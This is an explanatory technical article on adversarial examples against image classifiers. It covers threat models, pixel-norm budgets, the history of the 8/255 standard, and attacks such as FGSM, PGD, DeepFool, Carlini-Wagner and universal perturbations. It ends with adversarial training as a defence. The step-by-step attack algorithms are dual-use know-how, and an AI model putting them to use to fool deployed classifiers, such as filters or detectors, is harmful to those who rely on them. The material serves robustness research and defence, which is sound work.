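# Adversarial Examples in Vision Models: Pixel-Bounded and Embedding-Space Attacks

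## What an adversarial example is and what defines an attack

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model err even though the correct answer is still clear to people. Most of the well-known cases are images. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that labels a photograph of a pig an airliner after noise too faint for a person to notice is added. Spam filters and speech recognisers have the same weakness, and some of the research predates modern image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the subject to 1988 and to demonstrations in 2004 against the simple classifiers in spam filters.

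*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to study such inputs besides the obvious one, security. First, a deliberate search can find failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Second, such inputs let researchers compare classifiers with people. A classifier that beats humans on ordinary photographs can drop to chance accuracy, or well below it, once someone perturbs the pictures.

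### Images, losses and embeddings

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, which gives 784 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 154,587 in all. We can treat an image with $m$ numbers as a vector $x \in [0,1]^m$ and measure the distance between any two images of the same size.

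A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns one of $k$ labels to each such point. In a neural network, the function is a chain of layers, each of which turns one vector into another using adjustable numbers called weights, $\theta$. The last layer produces a score for every label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. A loss, $\text{loss}(\theta, x, y)$, measures how bad that answer is when the correct label is $y$. It is small if the network gives $y$ a high probability and large if it does not.

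Training lowers the loss over many labelled images by changing the weights. An attack, as Mądry and colleagues set it out, keeps the weights fixed and changes the image so that the loss goes up:

$$\text{training: } \min_\theta \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original, and $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The standard attacks for both problems follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each number in the image, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes training practical, computes it as efficiently as the gradient with respect to the model's weights.

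The layers before the last one also output a vector for each image, $\phi(x)$, called the image's embedding. The network, or part of a network, that computes it is called an encoder. Images with similar content tend to have nearby embeddings. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that brought adversarial examples to wide attention, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the images whose embeddings reached furthest along a random direction. These images shared visible features, such as a loop at the lower left of a digit, just as much as the images that most strongly activated a single unit. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in its separate coordinates.

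### The 2013 discovery

The other finding in that paper concerned an assumption nearly everyone made. If a network classifies an image correctly, then surely it classifies every image in the immediate neighbourhood the same way, since a tiny change to a picture of a car leaves a picture of a car. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and posed a minimisation:

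$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The goal is to find the perturbation $r$ with the smallest Euclidean length, $\|r\|_2$, that makes the network assign the label $l$ while every value in $x + r$ stays within the range of a valid image. This is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser, to minimise $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r, l)$. The loss term moves the network's output towards $l$, and the other term penalises large perturbations. They searched over the constant $c$ for a small perturbation that still produced the wrong label. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient method in the same year, according to NIST.

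It worked on every image they tried. AlexNet, the network whose 2012 result on the ImageNet photograph collection started the deep learning boom, labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per number, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2 / n}$, was 0.006508 over 64 examples, which they had picked at random without discarding any. On the scale of 0 to 255 that image files commonly use, this is less than two steps.

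The MNIST experiments show that whether a change defeats a network depends on its direction, not just its size. Random noise almost never points in a direction that does so. For a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average adversarial distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount, caused no errors in the same network at a standard deviation of 0.1. A version with 200 units per layer failed completely at an average adversarial distortion of 0.065 but made no errors under the larger noise. A model built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, had an error rate of only 0.8% under noise. Three linear classifiers got 5% to 18% of the noisy digits wrong, but they also got 7% to 21% of the clean training digits wrong.

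Szegedy and colleagues then tested the examples computed for one model on the others. An example that fools a model it was not computed for is now said to transfer, and the model the attacker computes it on is called the surrogate. The results were more mixed than they are reputed to be. Examples computed for the 200-unit network caused 20.3% errors in the 100-unit network, but those computed for the 100-unit network caused only 6.6% in the 200-unit network, and neither set caused more than 2.7% in the autoencoder model. Examples from a heavily regularised linear classifier transferred much better, causing 48.1% and 47% errors in the two hidden-layer networks. But their average distortion was 0.14, more than twice that of the examples computed for those networks. The larger distortion does not explain the whole effect, since Gaussian noise at 0.3 caused only about 5% errors in the same networks.

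They also split the MNIST training set in half and trained one network on each part. Examples built for one network caused a 5.9% error rate in the other, against 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while equally large noise caused only 2.7%. A minimal perturbation barely crosses the boundary of the network it was built for, so it may not cross another network's boundary. Adversarial examples do transfer between networks, but the strength of the effect depends heavily on how far past the first network's boundary the attacker pushes them.

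### Goals, knowledge and permitted changes

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of any defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An attacker may want any error or one particular error. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where $C$ is the classifier, an untargeted attack needs only $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$, whereas a targeted attack needs $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$ for a label $y^*$ that the attacker has chosen. The ostrich pictures came from a targeted attack. In some settings only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware author gains only when a filter passes the malware as harmless.

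An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and so can compute its gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. NIST places grey-box cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker can query the model many times, or can build examples on a surrogate model and rely on them to fool the target too. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, and point out that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness but not the reverse.

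The permitted changes usually take the form $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The most common distance is a norm of the difference in pixel values. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and $\ell_0$ is the number of values that differ. An attack held to such a limit is pixel-bounded. Researchers may fix the budget and look for the highest loss within it, or require a given error and look for the smallest distance that produces it, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Some papers count an example as adversarial only if the model classified the original correctly, while others count any change of answer.

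Real attackers often face different constraints. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will not mind as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-preserving perturbation. It is one step on a scale that runs from changes no human could detect, through inputs that need only look unsuspicious and inputs that need only contain some required content, to inputs with no restriction. They argue that most papers on defences assume the attacker needs a near-invisible change, without identifying anyone who does.

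An attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the stated goal, therefore means little by itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing these rates across threat models or objectives.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formalizes "the correct answer, as people judge it" using a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, which stands in for human judgement. For any input, $\mathcal{O}$ returns either the true label or a "garbage" value, $\bot$, meaning that no label applies. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is then any input $x^*$ that someone creates so that $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$.

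An ordinary photograph that a classifier gets wrong satisfies the inequality, though nobody made it to fool the classifier. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such photographs for *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes, discarded those that ResNet-50, a standard network, classified correctly, and chose clear images by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the automatic filter and 80 entered the collection. DenseNet-121, a network of the same period that was not used in the selection, classified about 2% of the collection correctly, while Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy near 90%. Gilmer and colleagues would count such a photograph as adversarial if an attacker supplied it, because they do not require the image itself to be special. Under the narrower definition, which requires someone to have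 built the input, the photograph is an ordinary error that someone has selected. The narrower definition has the practical advantage of excluding unaltered photographs, which have no original and no perturbation, and therefore no budget to measure.

"Fooling images", which show nothing recognizable, are related to adversarial examples but distinct from them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved such images by random mutation, keeping whichever ones raised a network's confidence in some label. The results looked like static or abstract patterns, yet the network gave some of them familiar labels with more than 99% confidence, including "cheetah", which KDnuggets' *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015) singled out. Pure static was harder to evolve than the publicity suggested, reaching that confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes,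 while regular patterns did far better. If the oracle's answer is $\bot$, the network's label is certainly wrong, but there is no clear correct label it should have given.

These images may not be entirely meaningless to people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed people 48 of the patterned images, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and people picked the network's label 74% of the time. With eight images of static, 81% of observers matched images to labels better than chance. But the participants had to choose a label, so picking "bagel" over "pinwheel" does not show that they saw a bagel.

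A pixel-bounded test makes sense only where the budget is small enough for label preservation, meaning that the altered image keeps the original's correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues changed an image's true label by altering 20 pixels, turning a handwritten 3 into a 5. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4, which published MNIST defences had adopted, hand-made changes led people to switch their label in 88% of attempts, and an automated method did so in 37%. If a classifier correctly answers "5" to the altered digit, a standard test records a successful attack because it compares the answer with the original label. A classifier that wrongly answers "3" passes the test. One defended model came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change within the 0.4 budget would alter its answer, but its answers matched people's labels on 12% of the hand-made examples.

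### What varies, what limits the change, what counts as success

Surveys often classify attacks by the "space" in which they take place. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) divides them into pixel-space, physically realisable and latent-space attacks, and describes latent-space attacks as manipulating a model's intermediate representations or embeddings. That description covers several quite different procedures, so it is clearer to specify separately what the attacker varies, how the change is limited, and what counts as success.

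An attacker can change an image's pixels or the input code of an image generator, a network that turns a short vector into a realistic picture. A small change to the code may alter a face's expression or the shape of a dog. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched a generator's codes for 1,008 images on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the competing labels. An experimenter can also change a network's internal activations directly, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they trained one network on perturbed hidden layers. There may be no picture that would produce the altered activations.

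The limit can be a norm on pixels, on the generator's code or on the activations, or a judgement of similarity by another model or by people. Each is a stand-in for the condition that the answer should not have changed. The pixel norm can be a poor stand-in. Tramèr and colleagues paste a pineapple over a goldfinch, which changes the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 19, but random noise with the same $\ell_2$ norm leaves the goldfinch clearly visible. They also prove that a distance which always ranked same-class images as closer than different-class ones would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

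Finally, a successful attack may produce a wrong label, an embedding close to or far from a chosen point, or a particular text output. The last applies to vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. These models have no fixed list of labels, so the experimenter has to define which answers count as success.

| Kind of attack | What varies | Usual limit | Success |
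|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-bounded attack on a classifier | Pixels | Pixel norm | Wrong label |
| Embedding-matching attack | Pixels | Pixel norm | Embedding near that of a chosen target |
| Latent-space attack | A generator's input code | Norm on the code, or human judgement | Usually a wrong label |
| Semantic attack | Something a person can name, such as colour, pose or age | Range of that property, or human judgement | Usually a wrong label |
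| Activation perturbation | A network's internal vector | Norm on that vector | Wrong label or changed text |

"Embedding-space attack" is an umbrella term for any attack whose objective, search variable or budget lies in a vector representation. It is not the opposite of "pixel-bounded", and the general formula that Guo and colleagues give for an attack makes this easy to see:

$$\arg\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{D}\big(\mathcal{F}(x), \mathcal{F}(x + \delta)\big)$$

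The budget applies to $\delta$, and $\mathcal{D}$ now measures the difference between two outputs of the network $\mathcal{F}$. Nothing requires those outputs to be labels. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be an encoder $\phi$ and $\mathcal{D}$ the distance between embeddings, and the attacker is pushing the image's embedding as far away as the pixel budget allows. To imitate a target image $x_t$ instead, the attacker solves

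$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x_t)\|_2$$

This attack has a pixel budget and an embedding objective. The reverse combination is also possible. Mądry and colleagues list similarity in the hidden-layer features of VGG, a widely used image network, as one possible limit on a perturbation. Under that limit, the attacker still changes pixels and aims for a wrong label, but the budget is measured in an embedding.

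## Perturbations limited by a pixel norm

A pixel-bounded attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$, as long as every value in the altered image stays between 0 and 1. The choice of norm can determine, for example, whether an attack produces a few bright dots or a faint texture over the whole image.

### The four norms

For a perturbation with $n$ values, the $\ell_p$ norm is

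$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p = 2$, it is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, so the limit, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest absolute change. The $\ell_0$ count of changed values is not strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation doesn't change the count, but researchers treat it as one.

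An $\ell_0$ budget lets the attacker change a few pixels, or in the extreme case just one, by any amount. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describe an experiment by Su and colleagues in which changing one pixel fooled three networks on 70.97% of the test images. Su and colleagues started with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, then mutated them at random and kept the ones that worked better. The attack needed only the network's output probabilities. Papers differ in how they count $\ell_0$ changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a colour pixel once even if several of its three channels change, whereas for an earlier attack they compare against, each channel is counted separately.

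An $\ell_1$ bound limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few values or spread over many. An $\ell_2$ bound penalizes large individual changes more heavily, because it squares them. An $\ell_\infty$ bound lets every value change by up to $\epsilon$, regardless of how much the others change.

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, is convenient for comparing the norms. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $n = 3{,}072$. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual budgets for three of the norms, and the rest of the table follows by arithmetic.

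| Norm | Usual CIFAR-10 budget | Change per value if spread evenly | Largest possible change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 12 | 1.0/255 | 1, the whole range |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. But an $\ell_2$ attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so a model's accuracy under one budget does not bound its accuracy under the other.

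### How 8/255 and 4/255 became the usual budgets

On the 0-to-255 scale of image files, a budget of 8/255 means eight steps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the first argument for a small $\ell_\infty$ budget in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not respond to smaller changes. This justifies a budget of about one step. For MNIST they used 0.25, because they reasoned that each pixel there is effectively ink or no ink and people read the altered digits easily.

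Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested perturbations of 2 to 128 intensity steps per pixel on ImageNet. They then limited them to 16 steps, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all, and attacks in that range already cause many errors. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to resist perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8 steps on CIFAR-10. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes these limits as typical.

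*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard with fixed budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It took these thresholds from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the perturbation should not change an image's true label. Researchers have since kept using them because earlier work did. *SORA* (2026), a paper on a fast way to train robust classifiers, uses 8/255 to match earlier work and drops to 3/255 only for a set of greyscale medical images, where a larger change might alter the true label.

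So the argument for 8/255 supports a range of budgets rather than a single number, because the budget only has to be large enough to cause errors and small enough to preserve labels. Mądry and colleagues, discussing a paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.7$, point out an upper limit. An attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

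People can often detect the larger of these perturbations, although papers often call them imperceptible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people ten bird photographs, each in its original form and with perturbations of up to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and asked whether each of the 50 images had been perturbed. People did poorly at the smallest budgets, but they spotted most of the perturbed images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand, so a casual viewer would presumably notice less. The study measured only whether people detected the perturbations, not whether they mistook one bird for another.

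The change appears milder when measured by automated similarity scores. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average score of 0.067 at 8/255 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Cropping the picture by two pixels and resizing it scores 0.074, and saving it as a near-lossless JPEG scores 0.006. The paper does not claim that the perturbations are invisible. The human trial is better evidence of what people can see.

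A lower budget makes sense for ImageNet because its larger images give the attacker more values to change. Redgrave and Czajka's measurements fit this. An undefended network with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 39.2% at a budget of one step and 6.5% at two. Another, trained on bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, fell from 73.7% to 0.15% at one step. Image size may not explain the whole gap, because telling 200 bird species apart is also harder than sorting images into ten broad classes. Undefended networks fail far below the usual budgets, so those budgets are useful mainly for comparing defended networks.

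### The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 solved a slow optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step. Close to the image $x$, the loss is approximately linear in the perturbation:

$$\text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + g^\top \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x\, \text{loss}(\theta, x, y).$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each value can move by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the rest. The best choice is to move every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

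$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(g).$$

The step uses only the sign of each gradient entry. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The same reasoning works for other norms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the largest increase of the linear approximation under an $\ell_p$ budget as $\epsilon \|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For $\ell_\infty$, this is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For $\ell_2$, the best step is $\epsilon g / \|g\|_2$, which points along the gradient. For $\ell_1$, the best step puts the whole budget on the single value with the largest absolute gradient, which causes problems in practice because pixels have a limited range.

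FGSM needs one pass of backpropagation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took 180 milliseconds per image on a CIFAR-10 network, while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds. FGSM was also effective on the undefended networks of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

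FGSM is weak because it relies on the linear approximation across the whole budget. Kurakin and colleagues ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a strong network of the period. Accuracy halved at the smallest budget, two intensity steps, and then hardly changed until the budget reached 32. Moving further in the same direction mostly took the image past the region where the gradient was informative. For this reason, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats FGSM as a minimum test that any robust model must pass, though passing it is little evidence of robustness.

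### A worked example: 150,528 small changes

A linear score shows how changes this small can add up. Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so that $n = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$, and a score $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ in which every weight has size 0.01 and some are positive and some negative. For a linear score the FGSM step is exactly the worst perturbation, $\delta_i = \epsilon\, \text{sign}(w_i)$ if the attacker wants the score to rise. With $\epsilon = 4/255$, every term then contributes in the same direction:

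$$\sum_i w_i \delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{4}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 23.6.$$

Now give each $\delta_i$ the same size but a random sign. The contributions are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\epsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{n} = \tfrac{4}{255} \times 0.01 \times 388 \approx 0.06.$$

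The worst-case shift is $n / \sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n} \approx 388$ times as large as the shift from random signs. Both perturbations change every value by 4/255 and have an $\ell_2$ length of $\epsilon\sqrt{n} \approx 6.1$, so they differ only in direction. To match the worst case, random signs would have to change each value by about 6, but the whole range from black to white is 1.

The advantage is smaller for smaller images, with a ratio of 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 28 for an MNIST digit. Both figures assume that all the weights have the same magnitude. In general the ratio is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, which ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to $\sqrt{n}$, when all the magnitudes are equal. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought they were close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to explain the networks' errors.

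### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method replaces FGSM's overlong step with several short ones and recomputes the gradient each time. Each step changes every pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, then clips the result so that no value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. The method repeats this about $1.25\epsilon$ times. For $\epsilon$ below 48, it caused more errors than FGSM, and its perturbations were finer and damaged the picture less.

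Mądry and colleagues identified this procedure as projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard method of constrained optimisation, and added a random starting point. (The attack climbs the loss, so it is descent on the negative of the loss.) The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x + \mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ returns the nearest permitted image. A complete attack runs as follows:

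1. Pick a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker shrinks the perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer, and also keeps the values in range.
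4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

The restarts matter because a network's loss has many local peaks, and a climb from one starting point may end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but had similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does, in which case a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. They noted that a few isolated higher peaks could still exist where gradient-based attacks would not find them.

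Running PGD for more steps and from more starting points still finds a few more errors. Their defended MNIST network was 95.6% accurate under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one start, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starts. PGD with random restarts remains the standard reference attack for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*.

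### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD keep the perturbation within a fixed limit on its size. Two other attacks, like the 2013 attack, look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, but they find it much more efficiently or reliably.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, works from the decision boundary. For a classifier with two classes, which decides by the sign of a function $f$, the boundary is the set where $f(x) = 0$. If $f$ were linear, the shortest route to it would be a straight line at right angles to the boundary:

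$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\, \nabla f(x).$$

A network is not linear, so DeepFool takes this step, linearises again at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary. With more than two classes, each step moves toward the nearest linearised boundary, so the attack cannot target a chosen label. DeepFool's perturbations were about five times shorter than FGSM's on small images and at least ten times shorter on ImageNet. This comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because it measures $\ell_2$ length, while FGSM changes every pixel by as much as its $\ell_\infty$ limit allows. DeepFool's perturbations were only slightly shorter than those of L-BFGS, which also aims for a short $\ell_2$ perturbation, but DeepFool ran many times faster.

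Carlini and Wagner's attack can. It keeps the two-term form of the 2013 attack, with $f$ as the penalty for not yet reaching the target label $t$:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

They changed three things. First, they tested seven penalties and found that the usual one, the cross-entropy loss that also serves for training, did badly. Their preferred penalty uses the logits $Z$, which are the network's raw scores before a final function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

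$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

This is how far the target class's score falls below the highest score of any other class. With $\kappa = 0$, it reaches zero as soon as the two scores are equal, and the optimiser then only shrinks the perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ requires the target's score to exceed the others by a margin, which makes the error more confident. The gradient of cross-entropy, by contrast, can be tiny near the original image and grow enormously towards the boundary, so no single constant $c$ keeps the two terms in balance.

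Second, they removed the constraint on pixel values by a change of variable. They set

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$$

and searched over $w$. Since $\tanh$ always lies between $-1$ and 1, every $w$ gives a valid image, and any standard optimiser will work without clipping. Third, they chose $c$ for each image by binary search, looking for the smallest value that still produced the target label. Afterwards they rounded the result to whole pixel steps and repaired it if the rounding had undone the attack. Most earlier work ignored this rounding, which matters when the changes are this small.

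The gains depend on the norm. Under $\ell_2$, the attack needed a perturbation of average length 0.32 to cause any error on ImageNet, while DeepFool needed 0.91. Under $\ell_\infty$, it succeeded every time for randomly chosen target labels on ImageNet, while FGSM succeeded 2% of the time. The iterative version of FGSM came much closer. On CIFAR-10, the attack's average $\ell_\infty$ change for a random target was 0.013, against 0.014 for iterative FGSM. For the easiest target, iterative FGSM found smaller changes, 0.0078 against 0.0092. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions of the attack typically took ten to a hundred times as long as earlier attacks.

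Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. In their replication, distillation made the logits about 80 times larger, so the softmax outputs rounded to exactly 0 or 1 and the gradients that earlier attacks relied on vanished. Their attack avoids this problem by working on the logits, and it succeeded on 100% of images with perturbations only slightly larger than those needed without distillation.

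### One perturbation for many images

These attacks all compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector $v$, with $\|v\|_p \leq \xi$, that changes the label of most images when added to them. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current $v$ already changes. For each of the others, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition to $v$ that changes the label, adds it to $v$, and projects the sum back onto the $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\xi$.

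With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10/255, vectors computed from 10,000 images changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. None of the validation images were used to compute the vectors. Even a vector computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, fooled one network on more than 30% of the validation set. The vectors also transferred between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of five others. These rates are not comparable with current ones because the budget is larger than the 4/255 now usual for ImageNet. But an attacker who has such a vector can attack a new image just by adding the vector to it, without access to the model.

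### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

A defender can run an attack during training if it takes little enough compute. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, which they recomputed as the network changed. On MNIST, error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left that error at 86% to 90%, as the worked example suggests.

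Mądry and colleagues put the aim in general form. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss the attacker can cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. For each batch of images, the algorithm runs PGD from a random start against the network's current weights. It then computes the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights, and updates the weights to lower that loss.

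The gradient treats the attacked images as fixed, although the attacker would respond to any change in the weights, so it is not obvious that training with it lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, shows that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers this loss, provided that the worst-case input is found exactly and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

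For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 steps of 255 and seven PGD iterations of size 2. This makes each update cost roughly eight times as much as in ordinary training, with seven passes for the attack and one for the weights. The 2017 results for their wide network were:

| Attack on the defended CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 iterations | 50.0% |
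| PGD, 20 iterations | 45.8% |

The same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training, so the defence lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight percentage points. Mądry and colleagues described the robustness as significant but "still far from satisfactory".

Two of their findings explain why earlier attempts had done worse. Training against FGSM at large budgets gave no resistance to PGD, because the networks learned to recognise the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces. Network size also mattered, because separating whole neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Small networks that could classify clean images well sometimes gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

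Later methods have raised the accuracies considerably, but the algorithm is still used as a baseline. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes PGD adversarial training among the baselines for a task on robust training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

### Why the norm still matters: recent work on $\ell_1$

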